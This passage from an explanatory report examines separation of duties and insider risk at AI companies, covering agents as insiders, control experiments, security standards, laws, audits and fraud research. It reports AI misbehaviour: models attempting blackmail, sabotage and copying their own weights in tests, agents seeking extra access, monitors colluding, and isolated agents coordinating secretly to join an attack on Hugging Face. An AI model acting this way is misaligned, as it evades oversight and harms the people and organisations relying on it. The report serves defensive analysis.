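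Agents also make colleagues less likely to notice misuse. An employee who needed help with an unfamiliar system used to ask a colleague, who might wonder why she wanted it. One Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, said such favours created "a little mutual awareness" and regretted losing them to Claude. The employee was writing about friendship at work, but the loss also matters for security. Job boundaries have weakened too. According to Business Today, the number of code changes that managers submit at Anthropic has doubled, so some of the people who supervise engineers now also write code.

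On the other hand, an insider who works through agents leaves a written record of her instructions, which she would not leave by talking to an accomplice in person. The model may also refuse to help. But refusal is a weak safeguard against employees who can run an unrestricted model, and the record is useful only if someone other than the insider controls it.

### Should an agent count as an insider?

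An agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust, and they suggest that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They would classify human and AI insiders by the same features, such as how much access they have, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide, and whether the problem began before or after they joined.

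AI agents can accumulate permissions, as employees often do when they change jobs and nobody cancels the old ones. An agent might also persuade a manager that it cannot finish a task without more access. A model that behaved well when the company adopted it may behave differently after an update or after someone alters its instructions, much as an employee can turn against the company after joining.

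Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, goes further in its memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, calling the potential insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. The memo concerns US government agencies and contractors, some of which already run models on classified networks. Apollo argues that insider risk requires only authorised access and a harmful act, whether or not anyone intended the harm. On that view, an agent that leaks a secret by mistake is as much a concern as a careless official.

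Apollo also points out that most US rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes built on them may not cover models. It recommends that agencies test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously and add controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring fail. These measures are sensible, although Apollo has a professional interest in recommending testing.

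The phrase "functionally indistinguishable" overstates the evidence. Researchers have seen models attempt blackmail and sabotage and try to copy their own weights, but mostly in artificial tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Apollo acknowledges that models may not act this way in real use. Martin and Mercer add that some apparent deceit has a more ordinary explanation. For example, a model that traded on inside information in one experiment may have been pursuing the goal of making money without understanding that its manager's disapproval should have stopped it.

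AI agents differ from people in several ways that matter for separation of duties. A dishonest human approver can lose her job or go to prison, and fear of this deters some people. Nobody can punish an agent in any meaningful way, and Martin and Mercer note that there is no agreement on who should answer for what it does. Vetting also does not work as well for a model, which has no criminal record, debts or former employers, so a company has to rely on tests and on what it knows of the training data. Researchers have also studied human behaviour for more than a century, and there is no equivalent body of research on AI systems.

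However, agents are easier to test than employees. A company can put a model through the same tempting situation 10,000 times with small variations, which no employee would tolerate. It can also read the agent's full record and withdraw all of its access immediately. But a faulty model, unlike a faulty employee, may be running in thousands of copies across the company.

A company should treat AI agents as insiders when it decides what they may access and how closely to monitor them, but it should not count an agent's approval as a person's. The second person in a two-person rule is valuable partly because she has her own judgement, her own reasons to refuse and something to lose.

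### Jing's experiment with four separate roles

Even if agents take on sensitive tasks, a company can separate the steps around them. Jing, an independent researcher in China, tested such a design with four roles in a September 2026 preprint. The AI agent is the planner and drafts an action. A policy gate, ordinary software that follows fixed rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a human. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor later reviews the log. The agent cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log.

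The gate's approval works once and covers only the exact contents of the file that the executor will run. Jing added both features after early versions failed without them. In one test, files could still be changed after approval, and two of seven altered files deleted a decoy. After the fix, none of the seven ran. When the system checked the file again just before running it, it blocked 90.3% of such changes, up from 61.3%.

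Jing wrote 313 test cases, including ordinary work, openly dangerous actions, disguised dangerous actions, interference with approvals and deliberate faults. The main result concerns 117 disguised attacks that could have run.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded, of 117 | Harmless tasks wrongly refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Simple gate | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Four separate roles | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
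| Four roles and a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The final drop came from the sandbox, an operating-system barrier that limits which files a program can change. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past the four roles. Because a sandbox limits access rather than dividing duties, the 7.7% figure does not show the effect of separation alone. The sandbox also caused all six wrong refusals, because the gate permitted work in some folders that the sandbox blocked. Matching the two sets of rules should prevent some of these wrong refusals.

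The headline figures come partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) succeeded. The simulation had also predicted five successes, but a different five, so the overall rates may have matched partly by luck.

Jing also tested the simpler option of telling a model to require approval before any dangerous action. Given this instruction, three models from different companies together permitted 78.1% of the dangerous actions. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request, so the figure overstates how often the models went ahead without asking. The models were also inconsistent, which is harder to attribute to the counting method. When Jing gave a model the same case five times, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the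 model.

The log silently lost records when more than one program wrote to it at once, a problem that matters more as the number of agents grows. It lost 9.7% of records with two programs writing and 31.3% with eight. Making the programs take turns fixed this but slowed writing. An investigator who relied on the original log could have cleared an agent whose actions were missing from it.

Jing designed both the defence and the attacks, and ran everything on one Windows computer. Jing has submitted the paper to a journal, but no reviewers have yet confirmed the results. The study supports the case for putting a gate and a sandbox around a single agent, but it did not cover collusion between agents.

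### Agents that were meant to be isolated

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest evidence that agents can work together even when their operator, OpenAI, has tried to keep them apart. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

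METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test would score them. A common task and a way to communicate were enough for them to coordinate without a shared grudge or a plan against OpenAI.

The earlier calculation of collusion risk relied on each person's dishonesty being independent, which is not true of agents like these. When more than half of a group joins the same forbidden activity, their choices are linked, so adding approvers that are the same kind of agent would do little to reduce the risk.

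The case is limited as evidence because OpenAI had given these agents a hacking task, and none of them had the job of approving another's work. An agent that reviews code in an office system might behave quite differently. Still, OpenAI believed the agents were isolated when they were not. A company that relies on a writing agent and a reviewing agent being separate should test whether they can exchange messages, including through shared files and services that nobody thought of as a means of communication.

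### Outside limits, separate credentials and a human who answers

The first requirement is to enforce the rules outside the model. A security standard from OWASP, which Jing cites, requires ordinary application code or a policy engine, never the model itself, to decide what an agent may do. The prompt can still include an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", but the system should also block deletions that lack approval, so that a persuasive message to the agent cannot change what its account can do.

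Each agent also needs its own credentials, separate from its owner's login, that expire early and give only the access its current task requires. The agent that writes a change should not be able to use the reviewer's account, and the log should link every action to both the agent and the employee who set it to work. Security staff can then cut off one agent without locking out its owner, and work out what each employee could do through all of their agents combined.

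AI reviewers are still worth having. A company can let a model block changes on its own but not approve sensitive ones. If the model wrongly blocks a change, the change is only delayed. Staff should also test whether the reviewer catches bad code. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues studied using one copy of an untrusted model to monitor another, and proposed mixing in code with known backdoors to see whether the monitor reports it. A monitor that fails to report the backdoors is either colluding or not good enough, and in either case the company can stop relying on it.

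A named person should answer for each sensitive approval. She should not be the person who set the agent to work, and she should see the change itself, not just an agent's summary of it. Logging her name closes the gap that Martin and Mercer describe, because there is then someone to question if the change turns out to be harmful.

Anthropic appears to accept the need for people in this role. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said in an amended filing that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Anthropic is considering changes to its safety policy to keep humans in charge of that work.

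Logging the name of the person who approved a change does little good if she has no time to read what she approves. The company can ask her to review only the few changes that affect model weights, logs, permissions or the release rules, as it can with second reviewers from outside a team. It must then protect the rule that selects those changes, because an agent or employee who can relabel a sensitive change as routine no longer needs anyone's approval.

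## What standards and laws require, and who checks

AI companies choose most of these safeguards themselves and can usually drop them without anyone's permission. Outside rules could change that, but the rules that now bind private companies mostly require them to describe or maintain defences against insiders, and leave them to decide which duties to separate.

### The controls in NIST's catalogue

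NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, often called SP 800-53, contains the best-known official wording on separation of duties. US federal agencies must use this catalogue to protect their systems, but private companies only have to if a contract requires it.

AC-5, the NIST 800-53 control on separation of duties, has two parts, which Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties* reproduces. An organisation must "identify and document" the duties that need separating, and it must "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". A written policy is therefore not enough if people's accounts still let them do both jobs. NIST's accompanying discussion, copied in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, warns that violations can span several systems. For example, an engineer may be able to approve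 code in the review tool and start programs on the computing cluster, and neither system's administrator would see anything wrong.

NIST's separation-of-duties control leaves each organisation to decide which duties to separate. Missouri's state government, for example, calls for different people to handle development, testing, administration and IT security. An AI company could technically comply by listing only two jobs that nobody would ever combine. An auditor therefore has to judge whether the list is adequate before checking whether the company follows it.

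NIST also offers optional additions, called enhancements, that require "dual authorization", its term for two-person approval. They have blanks too.

| Enhancement | What needs two people | Possible use in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Chosen privileged commands and other actions | Copying model weights |
| CM-5(4) | Changes to chosen parts of a system | Editing the release policy |
| AU-9(5) | Moving or deleting chosen audit records | Deleting logs of an unrestricted model |
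| CP-9(7) | Deleting or destroying chosen backups | Erasing the only clean copy of a model |

AC-3(2) requires only that the two people be authorised. CM-5(4), the enhancement for changes, also requires them to have the skill to tell whether a change correctly carries out what was approved, and makes both accountable for it. This is close to the nuclear rule that each person must understand the task. For both enhancements, NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

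NIST groups its controls into baselines for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high damage. AC-5 is in the moderate and high baselines, but none of the four enhancements is in any baseline. An agency can therefore meet the high baseline without requiring a second person's approval for any of these actions. NIST's August 2025 update to the catalogue did not change AC-5 or these enhancements.

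### RAND's five security levels

NIST's catalogue lists safeguards but not which attackers they would stop. RAND (2024) instead defined five levels of security for model weights, based on the type of attacker each level could probably defeat.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
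| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Level 3 is the first to cover insiders, but they also matter at higher levels because a state agency can recruit an employee. A company could reach Level 3 and still lose its model weights to an engineer helped by a foreign intelligence service.

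RAND based the levels on informed judgement, using a rounded average of experts' estimates of how feasible each kind of attack was for each kind of attacker. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. RAND's 2026 study of research secrets added five parallel levels and 44 ways of stealing such secrets. RAND calls that framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. It sets out what a given level of protection would take, and companies decide whether they need it.

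RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for reaching that level, adapted from NIST's catalogue. They are meant to protect against 31 highly feasible kinds of attack by organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

That means completing five to ten controls a week, which is ambitious. Three years after Snowden's leaks, the NSA had only partly completed its own reforms. The number of controls completed is also a poor measure of progress. A company that had completed 95% of the list would still lack 13 controls, possibly including the one that stops engineers from approving their own requests.

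The Level 3 report is a proposal. No law requires a company to follow it.

### The draft standard for Level 5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted requirements for Level 5, the highest level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They lead a non-profit task force that aims to make Level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and its working groups include security engineers from AI companies. Their text is also a proposal, version 0.1, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

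The draft sorts every job into one of five tiers by how much access it gives to protected models and critical infrastructure. People in the top tier are "custodians" of the weights. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a custodian. The company should enforce this technically, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key among several people, as in Shamir's secret-sharing scheme.

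Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected network. Only custodians may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including staff one tier below, must stay with a custodian while someone logs what they do. This is much stricter than Anthropic's 2025 procedure.

The machines that can read the weights are in isolated enclaves where nobody may write and run code interactively. All code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs, so even an engineer with approved access could not improvise a command to copy the weights. If she got past the other controls, a physical limit on outgoing data would still slow her down.

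Staff in every tier would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company would screen the lowest tier again every 18 months and custodians every 13. From the third tier up, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Thiergart and colleagues still consider private vetting inherently limited, and leave open whether companies can reach Level 5 without the government's help. They regard two-person approval as particularly important because a company cannot count on its vetting to find a skilled spy.

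The draft does not yet include AC-5, so it specifies when a second person must agree but not which standing jobs different people must hold. Later versions are planned to build on a fuller set of government controls. There may also be too few custodians for random selection of approvers to help much.

The draft also lets the company's chief security officer or the site manager certify that a secure facility meets the standard, so the person responsible for building the facility may also approve it. An outside assessor would be a better choice.

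### What laws and agreements say about insiders

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are substantially identical laws, according to Delaney and colleagues. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They must also review whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company, and report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 also requires the framework to cover how a large developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

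A company must follow the plan it publishes, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company that writes that two people must approve every transfer of weights has a legal duty to make sure they do, while one that writes only that it uses "appropriate access controls" takes on almost no duty. The laws therefore give companies a reason to leave specific promises out of their plans.

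The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must "protect against insider threats", including models that copy themselves out of the company's systems or sabotage work, as well as describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. A regulator could reasonably argue that a company fails to protect against insiders if one engineer, acting alone, can copy a model's weights. But Delaney and colleagues note that the Act does not state explicitly whether it covers models that a company uses only internally.

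In guidance published in January 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged operators of critical infrastructure to form insider-threat teams with members from several departments. The guidance is voluntary.

The White House accord of September 2026 is not legally enforceable either. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

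| Text | Force | Duty to separate roles | Duty to publish, report or accept an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AC-5 | Binds US agencies, and others by contract | Yes, for roles the organisation chooses | Document the roles |
| RAND's Level 3 report and the SL5 draft | Proposals | None | None |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a binding law | A general duty to protect against insiders | Report security measures and serious incidents |
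| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Binding | Only if the company's own plan includes one | Publish a plan and report on risks |
| CISA's guidance | Advice | None | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None that anyone can enforce | A promise to have an outside auditor |

### Confidential reports to regulators

Companies have a fair reason to keep some of this secret, because a public account of who approves transfers and which activity the monitors miss would help anyone planning to bribe or recruit an employee. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report misbehaviour by their models in a document they could largely summarise in public, and describe their defences against insiders in a separate annex that only the regulator would see.

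The annex would give the number of people with each kind of access and the rules for granting it. It would also cover vetting, the number of staff flagged as possible risks, breaches of security rules, and the operations that need more than one person's approval. It would include the results of tests in which someone plays a malicious insider, including an insider backed by a foreign intelligence service. Companies would update the report every quarter. If something seriously undermined their argument that a model was safe to use internally, they would have 14 days to send a new report.

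Two of the proposed rules for writing these reports would be especially useful. A company would have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain why it had left out any of the listed evidence. Without these rules, a regulator could not tell whether a company had no exceptions to its two-person rule or had not mentioned them.

Keeping the annex secret protects against outsiders more than insiders, because an engineer who has worked with the approval system for three years already knows most of what the annex would contain. A regulator that held the annexes of every leading company would also be a tempting target for spies and would itself need strong separation of duties.

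The larger problem is that companies would be describing their own controls. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports are worth little unless regulators can assess them. A regulator with five staff and no access to the company's systems could do little more than check that no section of the report was blank.

### How an outsider could check

An auditor who wants to know whether a company really requires two people for access to its weights should pick accesses at random from the storage system's log and ask the company to produce the approval for each one. If she started from the approval records, she would miss any access that bypassed the approval system.

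For each access, an auditor can check that the requester and approver were different people and that neither was an AI agent controlled by the other. She can also check that the approval came before the access and covered what the requester did.

If 5% of accesses lack a valid approval, an auditor's random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% lack approval, the chance falls to 45%, and the auditor would need to sample 299 accesses to raise it to 95%. Even that larger sample would have only a 3% chance of including a single theft among 10,000 accesses. Sampling can therefore show whether people routinely follow the approval rule, but it is a poor way to detect an isolated theft.

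The records also don't show whether approvers read what they approve. The auditor can check by planting test requests, such as a plausible one to send weights to an unfamiliar address. The system should block the transfer even if someone approves it. If approvers wrongly pass a share *q* of such requests, the chance that they refuse all *n* test requests is (1 − q)ⁿ. If they refuse 20 out of 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that *q* is below about 14%, provided the test requests are as hard to spot as a real insider's.

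The auditor needs 26 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that *q* is below 11%, the point at which carelessness outweighed collusion in the earlier example. That is a small number of tests for a company with thousands of requests a year.

Two people should register each planted request in a record that neither can change before anyone submits it. Otherwise a thief whose request raised suspicion could claim it was a test.

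The auditor should next ask for a list of everyone who can bypass the two-person rule, with the reason for each exception, who granted it, when it ends and when it was last used. She can then make her own list from the company's permissions, including what each employee could do through agents and emergency accounts. Any name on her list that is missing from the company's is a serious finding, because it means the security team doesn't know that person can act alone.

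Interviews can reveal what the systems do not record. The auditor might ask an approver what last Tuesday's request was for, or ask an engineer what happens at three in the morning when no approver answers. She could also ask whether anyone has refused a request from an executive, and what happened afterwards. She should choose the interviewees herself and meet them without their managers. Some will still be afraid to speak or will have been coached, so their answers are most useful for deciding which records to examine next.

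She could publish the results without helping an attacker much. For example, she might report that 297 of 299 accesses had a valid approval, that approvers refused 24 of 26 planted requests, and that 11 people could act alone. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires AI companies to publish such figures, though the public would learn far more from them than from a statement that the company has strong access controls.

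### Evaluators inside the company

A company's controls can slip for months between annual audits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An evaluator embedded in the company could notice problems that someone who visits once a year would miss, such as an approver who agrees to 40 requests in the last ten minutes of the day. She could also plant test requests at any time and attend meetings where managers discuss exceptions. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, which suggests that an outsider with real access can learn a lot in a short time.

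The same closeness threatens her independence. If the company chooses her, pays her employer and can end the arrangement, she faces the same incentives as a security engineer whose bonus depends on the launch. She will also make friends among the people she checks, and may hope to work for the company later. A confidentiality agreement could stop her from telling anyone what she found.

Nuclear regulators have dealt for decades with the problem of keeping inspectors independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They may not own shares in the companies they inspect, and they have to move to another site after several years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. An AI company could voluntarily copy much of this by letting an outside body choose and rotate the evaluators, paying for several years in advance, and giving the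 evaluators the right to report directly to the board and to a regulator.

The evaluators should also not design the controls they check. If one of them helps write the approval policy, an evaluator from another organisation should assess that policy.

### What makes security rules stick

Regulators in other dangerous industries have had to make companies spend money on security that customers do not notice. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that compliance depends on four things: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security.

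Checks on security rules vary across the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the guards at each nuclear plant about every three years by staging a mock attack, so a plant cannot pass on paperwork alone. The federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants had requirements and inspectors, but inspections stopped after Congress let its legal authority lapse in July 2023. A 2024 review by the US health department's inspector general found that the department's audits of privacy and security rules had covered only eight of 180 requirements, so a hospital could pass an audit even if its administrators shared one password.

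None of the current rules for AI companies fully meets this test. SB 53 carries penalties, but each company writes its own requirements. The White House accord includes an auditor but has no enforcement. NIST's catalogue has detailed requirements, but nobody checks whether a private company follows them unless a contract calls for it.

Mitch and colleagues outline three regimes for AI. Under the strictest, Congress would make security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models. A government institute would approve their security plans, inspect their sites and try to break into their systems. Under the second, the government would buy AI only from developers that outside assessors had checked. Under the third, an industry body would certify companies that volunteered. They also describe a looser arrangement in which companies regulate themselves with government help, which could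 include access to government programmes for vetting staff.

The researchers expect the compulsory regime to achieve the most security and impose the heaviest burden. They are judging from other industries, since nobody has tried any of the regimes on AI. The second regime might work better for separation of duties than its middling rating suggests, at least for companies that want government work. Federal buyers already know NIST's controls and could specify which actions need two people, which the controls leave open.

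The study also recommends matching requirements to a company's risk and resources. A start-up of 20 people could not staff eight separate teams, so it would either break a rule that required them or split the jobs only on paper. A regulator could instead require the start-up to keep its logs with an outside firm, and require full separation only from companies whose models are valuable enough for a state to try to steal.

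Penalties need a similar range. A regulator that can only shut a company down will seldom do so. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a plan to correct the fault, then imposing increasing penalties and, at worst, suspending operations. For example, if an inspector found three engineers who could bypass the two-person rule, the company might have 30 days to remove their access. If the engineers could still bypass the rule at the next visit, the company might pay a fine. After a third failure, it might have to stop using the model internally until an outsider confirmed that nobody could copy the weights alone.

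## What studies of fraud, shared decisions and double-checking show

No published study appears to measure whether separation of duties reduces theft, tampering or unauthorised use by insiders at AI companies. A brief search of recent preprints found policy proposals and analyses of the threat, but no comparison of companies or teams with and without the safeguard. Martin and Mercer call for more research even on where insider risk comes from. Neither Jing's experiment nor the NSA audit measured harm by insiders.

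A direct study would be hard to run, because serious incidents are rare and few companies build the most capable models. Suppose separation cut the yearly chance of misuse from 18.1% to 6.7%, as in the earlier example with approvers who pass 30% of bad requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers would need n company-years with separation and n without it:

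n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.181 × 0.819 + 0.067 × 0.933) ÷ (0.181 − 0.067)² ≈ 127

Collecting that much data from ten companies, five with the rule and five without, would take about 25 years. The researchers would also have to learn of every incident, including thefts the companies missed. The available evidence therefore comes from other fields, where incidents are more common or researchers can stage them.

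### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, publishes what it believes is the largest study of employees who defraud their employers. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, examiners answered an online survey about the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses, which covered 143 countries and territories.

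The examiners named the main weakness behind each fraud. In a third of cases the organisation lacked controls, in 19% somebody overrode an existing control, and in 18% managers had not reviewed the work. Override was the main weakness in about a fifth of frauds at every level of seniority, including those by ordinary employees. An AI company with a two-person rule therefore probably needs to guard against employees at any level bypassing it, not only the chief executive.

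Frauds with more participants cost much more.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million |

The larger groups also stole more per person. Split equally, the median loss is $55,000 for a person acting alone, $62,500 each for two people and up to $108,000 each for three or more. ACFE suggests that groups find it easier to get past controls. But a large opportunity may also require or attract more people, so the figures don't show how much of the extra loss comes from defeating controls.

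The earlier example assumed that each person's dishonesty was independent, so only about one in ten of the years with a dishonest employee also had a second one. In ACFE's data, 49% of frauds involved two or more people. Some of the accomplices were vendors or customers, and examiners who report their largest case will over-represent costly conspiracies. Separation of duties also raises the proportion, since it blocks some of the people who act alone. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that assuming independence is too optimistic.

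ACFE also compared losses at organisations with and without each of 18 controls. Separation of duties is not one of the 18, and the closest is probably job rotation or compulsory leave. Organisations with such a policy had a median loss of $65,000 and a median fraud duration of eight months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months at those without one.

The policy may not be the reason losses were half as large, because organisations that require leave are also larger on average and more likely to have the other controls. A more basic problem is that every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, so the data cannot show whether a control makes fraud less likely.

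A control can even lower the median discovered loss without preventing any fraud. For example, two companies might each suffer five frauds, of $10,000, $10,000, $20,000, $100,000 and $300,000. The company with better monitoring discovers all five, so its median is $20,000. The other discovers only the two largest, so its median is $200,000. An analyst who saw only the discovered cases would credit the monitoring with a 90% reduction, although both companies lost the same amount.

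### Do weak controls predict fraud?

Research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoids part of this problem by including companies with no known fraud. The US law, passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires larger listed companies to have an outside auditor report each year on whether the controls over their accounts work. A serious fault in these controls is called a material weakness.

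Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, asked whether auditors' reports on internal controls predict fraud that comes to light later. The 2015 working-paper version covers 14,093 annual reports, of which 1,488 disclosed at least one material weakness. Using settled lawsuits and government enforcement actions, the researchers found 127 frauds that became public within the next three years. More than 90% of them implicated the chief executive or the finance chief.

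The researchers matched companies that had a weakness with companies that had none but were similar in size, losses, mergers and other features. Fraud later emerged in 2.49% of the companies with a weakness and 0.92% of the others. A second method, which used the whole sample, gave a smaller gap of 1.24 percentage points, compared with an average fraud rate of 1.6%. The American Accounting Association (2017) put the increase at 80% or 90% when it announced the published results.

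However, a weakness alone is a poor warning sign of fraud. More than 97% of the matched companies with a weakness had no fraud that came to light in the period, and 91 of the 127 frauds followed a clean report.

The kind of weakness mattered more than the number. Weaknesses across the whole company, such as poorly trained accounting staff or a weak internal audit department, predicted fraud, but those confined to one account or process did not. Of 27 frauds already under way when an auditor reported a weakness, only five were in the area the auditor had criticised.

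This finding is only weak evidence against separation of duties, which usually works inside a single process, such as ordering and paying for goods. Most of the frauds were committed by top managers, who can move a false entry to another account if one is well guarded. A junior employee with access to only one process can't do that. For an AI company, the finding supports giving internal auditors and directors real power over executives, but it has little bearing on whether a second engineer should approve a transfer of model weights.

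Donelson and colleagues tested several other explanations. Disclosing a weakness might prompt an investigation that uncovers the fraud, but only three of the 36 relevant complaints mentioned the weakness, and dropping those cases did not change the result. Careless or dishonest managers might cause both the weakness and the fraud. If so, a weakness should also predict frauds that began afterwards, and it did not.

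Contrary to the other results, fraud took longer to be exposed at companies that had fixed their control weakness than at companies that had not, or for which no later report existed. The researchers could not explain this with confidence, but suggested that some companies may have done just enough to satisfy the auditor. The study did not assign weak controls to companies at random, so unmeasured differences between them may have affected the results. It also did not test separation of duties by itself.

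### Two officials and one bribe

Laboratory experiments can assign a second person at random, which makes cause and effect much clearer. In Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), 192 participants in Munich played a bribery game. "Four eyes" is a common name for requiring two people to make a decision.

One player, the briber, could send part of their money to an official, who received three times the amount. The official could reject the money, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and pay a small amount to do the briber a favour. The favour helped the briber but took a larger sum from other participants or from a donation to a medical charity. The same players played together for ten rounds.

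In some groups, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice won, so either official could veto the deal.

Corruption rose when two officials had to agree to a deal, even though a veto ought to reduce it. If each official independently agreed to a quarter of corrupt deals, both would agree to only about 6%.

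| Who decided | Corrupt deals completed |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
| Two officials sharing the bribe | 42% |

Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at seeing what would earn them the most in the long term. An official earns most in a single round by keeping the bribe and doing nothing in return, but the briber may then stop paying. Pairs also responded more strongly to the size of the bribe. Each extra unit of money offered raised the chance of a completed deal by about 6 percentage points with one official and 11 with two.

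The experiment's design makes this result less alarming for AI companies. A deal failed if the official cheated the briber, so some of the "uncorrupt" outcomes with one official may have come from greed rather than honesty. Both officials also profited, faced no punishment, knew they would meet the same briber again, and had no record to worry about. An approver is in a very different position if the request comes from a stranger, she gains nothing from it, and a protected log records her name.

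Later experiments have not settled the question. One put the second person on the briber's side and found no effect in a single round but smaller bribes when the game was repeated. Horten's student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (2018), found that letting two bribe-takers talk made no significant difference. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, the messages in Schikora's game may not have caused the extra corruption. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* uses the four-eyes rule as one of six examples of how anti-corruption measures can be costly, ineffective or counterproductive.

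### Pairs who lie together

Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi studied a simpler kind of joint dishonesty in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015). The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that report, then rolled a die in private and reported a number. If the two numbers matched, each player received that many euros. Each pair played 20 rounds, with about 20 pairs in each version of the game.

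Honest players would match in about 17% of rounds. The pairs reported a match about 82% of the time, while people who rolled both dice alone and kept the winnings reported one about 55% of the time. Having a partner therefore increased lying, even though people could also profit by lying alone.

Sharing the profit made a large difference. When a match benefited only the other player, the rate fell to roughly 42%. That is still far above 17%, so some people lied for a stranger. An approver with no stake in a request may likewise grant it out of kindness to a colleague.

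In 2021 Leib and colleagues pooled results from nearly 11,000 participants in experiments on joint dishonesty. They found that people tended to lie more when their partners lied more, and that lying increased over repeated rounds. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) connect such findings to Volkswagen, where senior managers ignored a device that made the company's cars appear less polluting, an example of how a second person can take part in dishonesty by choosing not to look.

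All these experiments involved only a few euros, and nobody risked a job or a prison sentence. The researchers also supplied the partner, whereas a real insider has to find one, and the first person she approaches may report her. The experiments therefore show which conditions encourage joint lying better than they show how often employees would do it.

Together, the experiments suggest that a second person is most likely to increase dishonesty when both people profit, they work together repeatedly, and nobody else will check. An AI company can create all of these conditions by accident. Suppose two engineers on the same team approve each other's changes for a year and share a bonus if the model launches on time. Each gains whenever the other's request goes through, and each expects a favour in return. Paying approvers from another budget and choosing them at random would remove the shared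 profit and the repeated pairing.

### Two nurses checking one dose

Even without collusion, an approver may fail to notice a bad request. Hospitals have much more data on this. Many require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them, especially drugs for children and drugs that are dangerous in the wrong dose.

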